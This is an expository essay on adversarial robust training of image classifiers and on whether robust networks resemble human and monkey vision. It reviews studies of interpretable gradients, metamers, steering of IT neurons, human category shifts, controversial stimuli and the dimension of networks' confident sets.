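Robust training discourages a network from relying on fine patterns that predict the label, which ordinary training does not do. It trains the network on pictures altered so that such patterns point to the wrong class. Mądry and colleagues stated the method as a single objective in 2017. Researchers have since used the resulting networks to change what people report seeing and how strongly neurons fire in a monkey's brain.

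### One step of robust training

Robust training looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss low even after an attacker has altered every picture in the worst way the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's search, and the minimum outside is training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 8/255, and each step went as follows.

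1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Adjust the pixels in seven steps of 2/255 by projected gradient descent, so that the loss for the correct label rises.
3. Keep the original label. If the network now calls a dog a cat, the label is still "dog".
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures.

After step 4, the old alterations may no longer fool the network, so the search starts again each time a picture comes up again. With seven search steps per parameter update, robust training takes roughly eight times as much computation as standard training.

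Step 4 does not account for how the worst alteration depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that a parameter change that lowers the loss on the worst picture also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks are not perfectly smooth, and seven steps find only an approximate worst case, but the loss on altered pictures still fell steadily during training.

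The method fails if the attack is too weak or the network too small. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks using an attack with one large step instead of several small ones, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of pictures this produced but gained no robustness against projected gradient descent. Some small networks that could learn the task from natural pictures gave every picture the same label after robust training.

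The budget must also be small enough that the original label stays correct. An attacker who can change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. When engineers choose a budget, they therefore make an assumption about which changes people would disregard. Tsipras and colleagues describe the set of allowed changes as encoding prior knowledge about human perception. Robust training aims to make the network agree with people about changes within the budget, so resemblances to human vision that go beyond the budget are more informative.

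### Why the network stops using non-robust features

Suppose a network's total evidence for "dog" is the visible evidence plus w times the evidence from a fine pattern, where w is a weight that training can adjust. In a photograph of a dog, the visible evidence is 2 and the pattern adds 3w. An attacker can lower the visible evidence only to 1.5, but can set the pattern's evidence anywhere between −3 and 3. If the loss is log(1 + e^(−total)), the results are as follows.

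| Weight on the pattern | Loss on the natural picture | Loss on the attacked picture |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0.007 | 1.70 |
| w = 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training pushes the weight up because this lowers the loss on natural pictures, whereas robust training pushes it down to zero to lower the loss on attacked pictures. A negative weight would not help, because the attacker could then leave the pattern at 3.

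Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, while robust training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they used only the well-correlated pixels. As they added the others, accuracy on natural digits rose and robustness fell.

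### What robustness costs

The patterns that robust training discards help networks classify natural pictures, so a robust network is usually less accurate on those pictures, as in the toy distribution with one strong feature and many weak ones. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on natural pictures after ordinary training. Robust training lowered that to 87.3% but gave the network a robust accuracy of 46%.

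The effect of robust training on accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training pictures of handwritten digits, robust training improved accuracy on unaltered pictures, much as adding extra examples would. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and with the full set, robust networks did worse than ordinary ones. A shortage of training pictures therefore does not explain the loss of accuracy in these experiments.

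RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, shows how the trade-off has developed. These are some of its entries as of 3 April 2026 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a budget of 8/255.

| Entry | Natural pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First place, a single large network (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Third place, a mixture of two networks (2024) | 83.08% | 41.80% |
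| Sixth place, a mixture of two networks (2024) | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| Last place, a small network (2020) | 53.83% | 18.95% |

The leading network trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images. Both mixtures combine a robust network with another network, and the sixth-placed mixture gains 10 points on natural images but loses about 4 under attack. Accuracy and robustness are thus easier to combine than results from single networks suggest, but there is still a trade-off between them among the entries.

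The ranking uses each entry's lowest accuracy under any known attack, which can be lower than its accuracy under the standard set of attacks. The second-placed entry would have come first with its score of 44.78% against the standard set, but an attack better suited to its design reduced its accuracy to 42.25%.

Even the leading network keeps only about 57% of its correct answers under attack. Robust training lowers the reward for using fragile features, but the resulting networks still sometimes depend on them.

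### Gradients that people can interpret

The gradients that attackers use also show which pixels most affect a network's answer. Tsipras and colleagues displayed these gradients as images. For ordinary networks, the gradients looked like noise, but for robust networks they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest, so the difference did not come from elaborate processing.

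Tsipras and colleagues then altered pictures far more than training had allowed. On Restricted ImageNet, they had trained one network against changes of Euclidean length 1, and they now allowed a length of 40. Following the robust network's gradients produced pictures with recognisable features of another class, which could often pass for members of that class, whereas following the ordinary network's gradients produced noisy versions of the original. Training at length 1 does not directly determine what a change of length 40 should look like, so this resemblance to human vision is not simply built in. They called these experiments exploratory, and their evidence consisted of example pictures, not tests with people.

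Later work supports the finding but limits it to some robust networks, because making a network more robust doesn't always make its gradients more meaningful to people. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) used an automatic measure of perceptual similarity to compare gradients with the direction that makes a picture more probable as a natural picture. On CIFAR-10, the match improved as networks became more robust, peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then got worse, with all three robustness methods tested.

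Robust training also changes a network's internal activations. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, report that the representations of robust networks are approximately invertible, so one can recover something close to the original picture from the activations. This is harder with an ordinary network, as the control pictures of Ilyas and colleagues showed.

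Invertibility shows that a robust network's activations preserve much of what people see in a picture. The network may still use that information differently from people when it classifies the picture. One successful reconstruction also doesn't show that every picture with the same activations looks the same to people. Experiments with metamers test this.

Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust classifier's gradients to adjust pixels and raise its score for a chosen class. With one classifier per dataset, trained only to assign labels, they could generate new pictures, fill in missing parts, sharpen blurred pictures and turn one kind of object into another.

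Other researchers adapted the method. *MAGIC* (2022) used a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small budget, because it produces usable pictures and still classifies accurately. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), a diffusion model makes the picture by removing noise step by step, while a robust classifier's gradients steer it towards the chosen class. Both results support the claim that robust gradients contain features people recognise. They don't show that the classifier requires all the features people would look for, since a generator can succeed by adding only some of them.

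### How sensitive monkey neurons are

If robust training makes networks more like brains, the two should react about equally to small changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, tested this in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This is the last stage of the brain pathway that supports object recognition, and they compared it with the last layer of a network before the output. They recorded from 21 sites, each of which can pick up several neurons, and measured

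sensitivity = the average over pictures of the largest change in response within the budget, divided by the response's standard deviation across natural pictures.

The division allows a comparison between neurons, which fire so many times a second, and network units, whose numbers have no fixed scale.

The researchers could not compute gradients for the monkey's brain, so they fitted a robust network to its responses and attacked the network instead. They showed the altered pictures to the monkey, used its responses to improve the model, and computed better attacks for the next day. Over the last four days of the six-day experiment, the effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7-fold.

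Units in two robustly trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's neurons, while units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons. The common belief that brains are more robust therefore fit the ordinary network but not the robustly trained ones. The comparison favoured the brain, because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients and those on the brain used only a model of it. Better attacks on the brain could only have shown the neurons to be more sensitive.

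A change of Euclidean length 1 was enough to affect the neurons, which is smaller than the change of length 1.73 from turning a single pixel from black to white. Fifty people judged whether two pictures were identical, and they detected changes of length 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. So a monkey's visual system responds to changes that people can barely detect, if at all. If human brains are similar, a person's visual states also respond to features that the person cannot see, which weakens the contrast with networks that the argument from imperceptible features relies on.

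Larger changes to the pictures overrode the neurons' usual preferences. Guo and colleagues took pictures from the category that each site responded to least and altered them to raise its response. Across 17 sites, changes with an average length of 4 raised the response to the level for the site's preferred category. At length 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like members of those categories, so a strong response from such a site doesn't reliably indicate what the animal is looking at.

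Networks and brains that are equally sensitive may still achieve their robustness in different ways. Neurons respond somewhat randomly, and adding similar randomness to a network also makes it more robust. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) compared the internal activations of such networks with those of adversarially trained ones and found different mechanisms. In the networks with added randomness, the responses to a natural picture and to its altered version overlap.

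### Small changes that alter what people report

Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why perception seems stable even though neurons are sensitive. Later processing in the brain may correct the neurons' errors, or people's recognition may be less robust than it seems. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, looked for evidence for the second explanation.

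They computed changes on four versions of a ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained to withstand changes of Euclidean length 1, 3 and 10. They showed the altered pictures to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, cat and crab. They focused on changes of length up to 30, because random changes of that size do not stop people from recognising objects. By comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

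Changes computed on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, but those computed on the network trained at length 3 had a very large effect. When these changes had length 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category, with the same limit on the size of the change, had no effect.

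The result held for other starting pictures. People chose the target 51% of the time when the original photographs of the nine categories came from a different source, 55% of the time for arbitrary photographs from the internet, and 70% of the time for random noise. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds also made little difference, which suggests that the effect, unlike the errors Elsayed and colleagues found with brief glimpses, doesn't come from hurried looking.

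As with gradients, more robustness was not always better. Changes from the network trained at length 3 disrupted people's answers more efficiently than those from the network trained at length 10, and changes from the network trained at length 1 affected people much less. Even changes from the best network had to be about twice as large to cause the same proportion of errors in people as in a second robust network.

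The main doubt concerns the size of the changes. A change of length 30, spread evenly over a picture with 150,528 values, moves each value by about 0.077, or 20/255. That is well above the 8/255 in the RobustBench table. Guo and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that above a length of 20 one can fool people by pasting in an object of the new category. If the pasted object differs from the background by 0.3 per value, a length of 30 is enough for a square about 58 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide. The comparison with blended photographs does not rule this out, because blending spreads the change thinly over the whole picture.

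A picture that makes people change their answer is no longer an adversarial example in the sense used here, and a robust network that calls it "cat" may well be right. Changes made using the robust network alter people's answers, while those made using the ordinary network don't, even with the same budget and design.

This shows that people and robust networks are sensitive to some of the same changes, but not that they share the category "cat". Suppose a network classifies stuffed dogs as dogs and people do not. Adding a muzzle and floppy ears to a picture of a cat could still make both classify it as a dog. The experiment only uses pictures generated using the network, so it cannot reveal what people would call a dog but the network would not. Limiting people to nine buttons also hides differences, because someone who sees a strange mixture of dog and crab still has to press one button.

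### Steering neurons with robust and ordinary networks

Experimenters can also use a robust network to set the activity of chosen neurons. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from small groups of sites, typically ten, in the IT cortex of three monkeys. On the first day, each monkey saw more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, the researchers fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses and used it to alter new photographs so that one site would fire more and the others would stay the same. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs.

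In one set of tests, the responses of three target sites rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, where four standard deviations cover roughly a site's whole normal range. The first site fired between 54 and 294 times a second for the original photographs and an average of 514 times a second for the altered ones. The other sites mostly stayed close to their usual activity. With more complicated targets that involved several sites at once, the average intended change was 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the side effects for single pictures. The model consistently predicted better control than the altered pictures achieved in the monkeys' brains.

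The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, who suggest that many different states of IT cortex may correspond to the same percept. If so, a visual state can respond strongly to a feature that doesn't change what the animal sees, which counts against the premise that the features a state responds to determine its content. But the researchers did not test what the monkeys saw.

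To tell whether a robust network succeeds because it is robust, one has to run an ordinary network through the same test. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* describes such a comparison between a ResNet-50 and its robust version. The two networks predicted a monkey's IT responses to natural photographs almost equally well. According to Prince (2025), the researchers used each network to make 11 versions of each of 10 photographs, meant to raise, maintain or lower a site's firing by set amounts. They showed these images to the monkey the next day.

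Pictures from the robust network controlled the neurons far better than pictures from the other network did, reliably making firing rise and fall in the predicted order. This difference had not shown up in responses to natural photographs, because in those photographs the fine features that separate the networks vary along with visible ones.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, used small adversarial changes to probe many networks that predict brain responses well. They found brain-like directions of sensitivity in the robust networks but not in the ordinary ones. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes a larger control experiment with five macaques and ten networks, some of them adversarially trained. The experiment also covers earlier visual areas.

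An ordinary network's failure to control a neuron is harder to interpret than a robust network's success. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* explains how the failure can come from the model that researchers fit to predict the neuron's response from the network's features. Suppose the response equals a visible feature a, which has a standard deviation of 1 across natural pictures. The network also computes a fine feature v, which has a standard deviation of only 0.02. A fitted model that predicts a + 5v correlates with the neuron at 0.995, so the mistaken 5v term is hard to detect using natural pictures.

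According to this model, the most effective change of length 1 is almost entirely in v. The model predicts that this change will raise the neuron's response by 5.1, but the response rises by only 0.2. The same model would correctly predict the effect of a picture in which another network had raised only a. So an ordinary network may contain the feature that a neuron responds to and still fail to produce changes that control the neuron's response, because the fitted model also gives weight to features that don't affect the neuron.

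## Where robustly trained networks still categorise differently from people

Robust training does not directly teach a network how to classify pictures that lie far from any photograph. For ImageNet networks, the training commonly allows each value in a picture to change by up to 4/255. Changing all 150,528 values by that much moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 6, whereas two photographs are typically about 130 apart.

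Suppose someone gradually changes a photograph of a dog into a photograph of a cat, and the two photographs are a distance of 130 apart. One network switches its label from "dog" to "cat" at a distance of 20 from the dog photograph, and another switches at 110. Both keep the correct label when either photograph is moved 6 along this path, yet they disagree about every picture between 20 and 110. If people switch at about 65, they will disagree with each network on roughly half of those pictures.

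Robust accuracy measures whether a network's labels stay stable under small changes to natural photographs. Experimenters need images that differ more from those photographs to test whether the network and people draw the boundaries of a category in the same place.

### Pictures that a network treats as the same

Metamers are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. For example, two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour because they produce the same responses in the eye. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could recognise metamers made for neural networks.

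Every classifier has a huge number of metamers. The last layer of a ResNet-50 before the output has 2,048 activations, so a picture can generally change slightly in at least 148,480 independent directions without affecting them. Metamers can reveal excessive invariance, where a change that matters to people does not affect the network, which is the opposite of the problem exploited by adversarial examples, where a change that people disregard does affect it.

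To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations A for a photograph at a chosen stage. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels in 24,000 steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

where A′ stands for the activations that the new picture produces. Ilyas and colleagues built their robustified pictures in much the same way. In a network that passes pictures straight through its layers, a match at one stage produces a match at all later stages, including the label. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of randomly paired pictures did, and if the network put both in the same category.

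Feather and colleagues used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category, so guessing would score about 6%. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people classified about 89% of natural photographs correctly. Feather and colleagues had people choose a category rather than judge whether a metamer looked identical to its photograph, because people can notice differences that are irrelevant to recognising the object.

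For all ten ordinary networks in the main experiments, metamers from later stages were harder for people to recognise, and people recognised those from the last stages at close to chance. Many looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results.

Metamers from all five robustly trained networks were significantly easier to recognise than those from ordinary networks, while training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But people still recognised metamers from the late stages less well than natural photographs. The scores may also overstate how recognisable the metamers are, because a person with only 16 options can often guess correctly from a badly distorted picture.

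More robust networks did not reliably produce metamers that were easier for people to recognise. Across 26 networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between robustly trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 robustly trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution, and the other had a first stage modelled on the visual cortex. The first network's metamers were much easier to recognise.

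Other networks also failed to recognise most late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. In general, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were also hard for other networks. Much of the information a network discards therefore seems to be peculiar to that network, rather than information that all networks discard and people notice. Metamers from robustly trained networks were easier for other networks to recognise, as they were for people, which suggests that robust training removes some of these peculiarities.

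Individual people might have similar peculiarities. Nobody can compute a person's metamers from their brain activity, although *MAME* describes a way to explore metamers using people's responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design greatly reduced networks' peculiarities, so a recognition system need not have them to the same degree.

Failing the metamer test is more informative than passing it. If a network's activations are the same for a photograph of a bear and for a picture in which people see no bear, those activations leave out something that people need to recognise the bear. Passing would not show that a network categorises as people do. A program that copied its input would also pass, because no two different pictures produce the same copy.

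### Pictures on which two networks disagree

Metamers compare one network with people. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed comparing two networks at a time, using images that the networks classify confidently and differently. If network A is to see a 7 and network B a 3, the simplest score for an image x is

min{p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x)},

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that the networks give to the digits. The score is high only if both probabilities are high. The search starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise a slightly stricter version of this score.

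The method needs no perturbation budget and no assumption about the correct label. The two networks classify the image differently, so at least one classification must differ from the human one, whatever people see in the image.

Golan and colleagues tested nine models on handwritten digits and seven on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 60 people rated how likely each class was to be present in controversial and natural images. The model whose ratings came closest to the human ratings was trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are. Two robustly trained networks came next. On the controversial images alone, the three did not differ significantly. None of the models predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

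When Golan and colleagues paired two ordinary networks, people usually saw no object in the resulting images. Such images show that the networks differ from people, but they are a poor test of the boundary between two categories. A classifier trained to separate cats from horses, for example, is not trained to handle a picture that contains neither. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of robust networks often produced such images too. A fairer test of robust networks would therefore use pictures in which people see an object.

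### Four robust networks and 60 people

Reznik and colleagues obtained such pictures from BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers and a choice of class into a picture resembling an ImageNet photograph. They changed the pixels only through BigGAN's inputs, which were 128 random numbers and two more that set the mixture of the two classes. An evolutionary search tried 22 sets of inputs at a time and moved towards those that made the two classifiers disagree more confidently. The search didn't use the classifiers' gradients, so a classifier could not do well just by having gradients that were hard to follow.

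All four classifiers were robustly trained with a budget of 4/255. For each of the six pairs of classifiers, Reznik and colleagues used every ordered pair of different classes from a list of eight that included lion, golden retriever and race car. One classifier might call a picture a lion, for example, and the other a golden retriever. The researchers kept three pictures for each of the 56 combinations, or 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures in all.

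Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, and ten people judged each picture. They chose between the two classes without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The right-hand column below gives each network's agreement with them on the 504 pictures that targeted it.

| Network | Accuracy on natural photographs | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
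| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

None of the four differed significantly from the 50% expected by chance. The participants were not simply guessing, because a person's answer matched the majority answer of the other nine people who saw the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The networks did no better on the clearest pictures. When all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched it 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while other people's majority answer was right at least 92.6% of the time.

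Reznik and colleagues also used a score that gives more weight to confident answers and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The two convolutional networks showed a faint correspondence, with ResNet-101 scoring 0.102 and ConvNeXt-L 0.148, both significantly above zero. The other two networks' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

### Whether the design forces the result

The four networks' average agreement with people must be 50%, as it is in the table. This is because the two networks that a picture targets always give opposite answers, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. But the design does not force each network to score about 50%. A network that categorised pictures as people do could have scored over 85%, and the other networks would have scored far below 50% on the pictures that paired them with it.

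Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to check whether the experiment could have identified a network with human-like categories. They took one network at a time and generated artificial answers from its preferences between the two classes, adding enough randomness to match how much the real participants disagreed. The network agreed with these artificial participants on 85.5% to 87.9% of the pictures that targeted it. The experiment could therefore have identified such a network, but it found none among the four.

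The experiment could not have given all four networks high scores, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion much. If two networks both categorised as people do, the search should not have found pictures on which they confidently disagree and people have a clear answer. It found confident disagreements for every pair, which leaves the possibility that only one of the four categorises as people do. The simulation shows why people's answers count against that possibility too.

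The 50% figure doesn't measure how often the networks and people would disagree about ordinary photographs, because the search was designed to find disagreements. Each network still classifies at least 71% of natural ImageNet pictures correctly from among 1,000 classes. The 1,008 pictures could all have come from a few odd regions between categories.

People had to choose between two classes, even for strange pictures they would have called "neither". This is a smaller worry, and it can't explain the results for pictures on which people were certain.

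### Networks that the pictures did not target

The comparison between 50% and 85% is also unequal because Reznik and colleagues searched for pictures that would expose a particular network's weaknesses, and no equivalent search is possible for a particular person. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, recommend making conditions as equal as possible for both. Pictures that targeted neither the network nor the person come closer to this.

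Each of the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures made for the other three. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more robust networks from RobustBench that they had not used to make the pictures.

| Comparison on the same 1,008 pictures | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 networks and a person | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 networks | 67.2% |

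The gap between the first two rows is 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). It is much smaller than the gap on targeted pictures, which suggests that many of the disagreements are specific to one network, as with metamers. But it still shows that these robust networks do not behave like additional human participants. The choice of pictures may still put networks at a disadvantage, because a picture that two robust networks classify differently may also lie near the decision boundaries of other networks with similar training.

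The networks seem to differ from people in some of the same ways. Suppose every picture has one correct answer by the human standard, and people and networks make mistakes independently. To produce the first two rows of the table, people would have to be right about 90% of the time and networks about 72%. Two networks would then agree on 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%, of the pictures. They actually agreed on 67.2%, so some of their mistakes probably coincide. But pictures that are hard for everyone would also raise the figure, and this calculation leaves them out.

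More robust networks did not agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues tested whether two measures of agreement with people correlated with the 17 networks' size, accuracy on natural pictures or robust accuracy. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, even without correcting for the number of tests, so the study could have missed a moderate link.

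The experiment also included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that robust training brings gradients, metamers and effects on neurons closer to human or monkey vision. A robust network can share many of our sensitivities and still put the boundary between a lion and a golden retriever in a different place than we do. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to learn what pictures of each class look like, as well as how to label them. This might guide a network in regions that robust training doesn't reach, but nobody has yet tested whether it improves agreement on pictures like these.

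### Everything a network confidently calls a cat

Individual pictures can show that a network and people disagree, but not how much of the space of possible pictures the disagreement covers. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure this. For each class c, they defined the set of all pictures to which a network gives that class with high confidence:

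{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. Membership depends only on the network's output, so the name doesn't imply that the network perceives anything. "Confident set" is a more neutral term.

To sample the set, they started from a picture of random noise and followed the network's gradient until its confidence passed 90%. They repeated this from many random starting points to build a large collection of pictures, then estimated the collection's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its pictures vary.

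Their first estimate, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the main directions in which the pictures vary:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

The second estimate uses the distances from each picture to its two nearest neighbours in the collection. In d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than t times as far away as the first is t to the power −d. The second is therefore more than twice as far away a quarter of the time in two dimensions, but only about once in a million times in 20. Estimating a high dimension takes an enormous number of samples, so for the networks this method gives only lower bounds.

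A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which is the largest possible dimension. The estimates for one class were roughly as follows.

| Set of pictures | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 10 | 20 |
| Confident set of an ordinary network | 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Confident set of the most robust networks | 250 | At least 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential because the volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension. Halving every dimension produces 1,024 regions in 10 dimensions, but in 3,060 dimensions the number of regions has more than 900 digits. They conclude that a network confidently classifies exponentially many pictures as cats that people do not.

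The same gap appeared with larger pictures. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of one class.

### What the dimension measures

The literal dimension of a confident set does not depend on how robust the network is. If a network's confidence is above 90% for some picture, it stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction, so every such set has the full 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the sampled pictures spread out, which depends on how the researchers sampled them.

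The starting points strongly affect the result, because random noise spreads equally in every direction. A million pictures of unaltered noise, as many as the largest collections contained, would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because of sampling error. The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly shows that the search ended close to where it began, and it contains little information about cats. It is still striking that the ordinary network confidently calls almost any picture of noise a cat after only a small change.

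An experiment with CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions and gives each pair a similarity score, gave a similar result. Salvatore and colleagues searched for pictures that scored at least 0.6 with captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and for pictures that scored as highly with a string of random letters. In both cases the pictures looked like noise, and the participation ratio, a measure of the dimension of each set of pictures, was above 135,000. The researchers could not use dimension to distinguish the real captions from the gibberish.

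CLIP scores photographs at only about 0.3 with short captions such as "an image of a cat", so the threshold of 0.6 probably excludes most ordinary photographs of the captioned object. Robust CIFAR-10 networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident about test pictures that they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90% excludes many of these. A network's confident set, the images it scores most highly, may therefore leave out much of what it would label "cat".

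### From dimension to vulnerability

Salvatore and colleagues propose that these sets explain adversarial examples. If the pictures that a network calls a cat fill nearly all of the space, any picture of a dog will be close to one of them. They illustrate this with a model in which the confident set is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

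(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in directions that the ellipsoid lacks, and the second is the distance beyond its edge in the directions it has. For CIFAR-10 pictures, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

The model explains why closeness might increase with dimension, but it doesn't fit adversarial attacks closely. Changing every value by the usual 8/255 gives a squared length of only about 3, far less than 50. Under the model, the gap that remains for the most robust networks also matters little. With the radii the researchers used, the second term is zero for both 250 and 10 dimensions, and the first gives squared distances of 470 and 510. If dimension were the whole explanation, networks at 250 dimensions would already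 have gained most of the available distance, yet small attacks still fool them on more than a quarter of test pictures.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The more robust networks had confident sets with lower dimensions, and the search had to move further from random noise to reach them. The squared distance rose from near zero to about 600, more than the average of 512 between two random pictures. When the search started from photographs of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise.

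These correlations link a network's stability near photographs to its behaviour far from them, but the two predictions are not independent. When a small change to noise is enough for a network to assign it to a category, the altered pictures remain as evenly spread as the noise was. A short distance therefore tends to produce a high participation ratio, whatever the category's shape.

They also don't conflict with Reznik and colleagues, who found no link between robustness and agreement with people. Neither robust accuracy nor the participation ratio involves human judgements of the sampled pictures, and the 18 networks covered a much wider range of robustness.

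### Whether photographs can stand in for people's categories

Salvatore and colleagues compare a network's confident set with natural photographs of a class, which they treat as the pictures that people would confidently assign to that class. This is too narrow, because people also recognise cats in line drawings, silhouettes and photographs with altered colours, and on television screens full of static. A photograph of a cat also still looks like a cat after invisible noise is added, so by the strict definition the human category has the full 3,072 dimensions too.

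The comparison also samples the two sets of pictures differently. The photographs come from cameras, while the networks' pictures come from a search that starts with noise and stops as soon as confidence is high enough. An equivalent procedure for people would add a cat to random noise until they could confidently see it. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that photographs of cats have a participation ratio of 10 and each value has a standard deviation of 0.25.

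| Mixture | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10 |
| Half photograph, half noise | 54 |
| A quarter photograph, three quarters noise | About 1,090 |

People would probably recognise many cats in the half-and-half pictures and fewer in the last row. Nobody has measured where the limit lies, so the human figure could be several times higher than 10 and conceivably close to the 250 of the most robust networks. The published ratios therefore don't reliably measure how much larger a network's category is than ours.

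The pictures are better evidence. Those from an ordinary network look like noise with no cat in it, and a fairer estimate of the human category would not change that. Most pictures from the robust networks also look like noise. The exceptions come from the most robust networks and the classes with the lowest participation ratios. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable deer, dog and horse, with ratios of 80, 133 and 140. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios of about 1,400 or more and produced nothing recognisable.

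Salvatore and colleagues judged these pictures by eye and did not test participants. Feather and colleagues found such tests essential with metamers, because impressions from a few examples did not reliably predict experimental results. A formal test is unlikely to change the verdict in the clearest cases, such as a picture of static that a network confidently classifies as a cat. Testing would matter more for robust networks, whose pictures often contain textures or parts of objects that some people might recognise.

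## What content can be attributed to a robustly trained network

Robust training affects two premises of the argument from imperceptible features: that the network's classification depends on features a small perturbation alters, and that people cannot perceive those features. It does not affect the remaining premise, that the features a state responds to determine its content.

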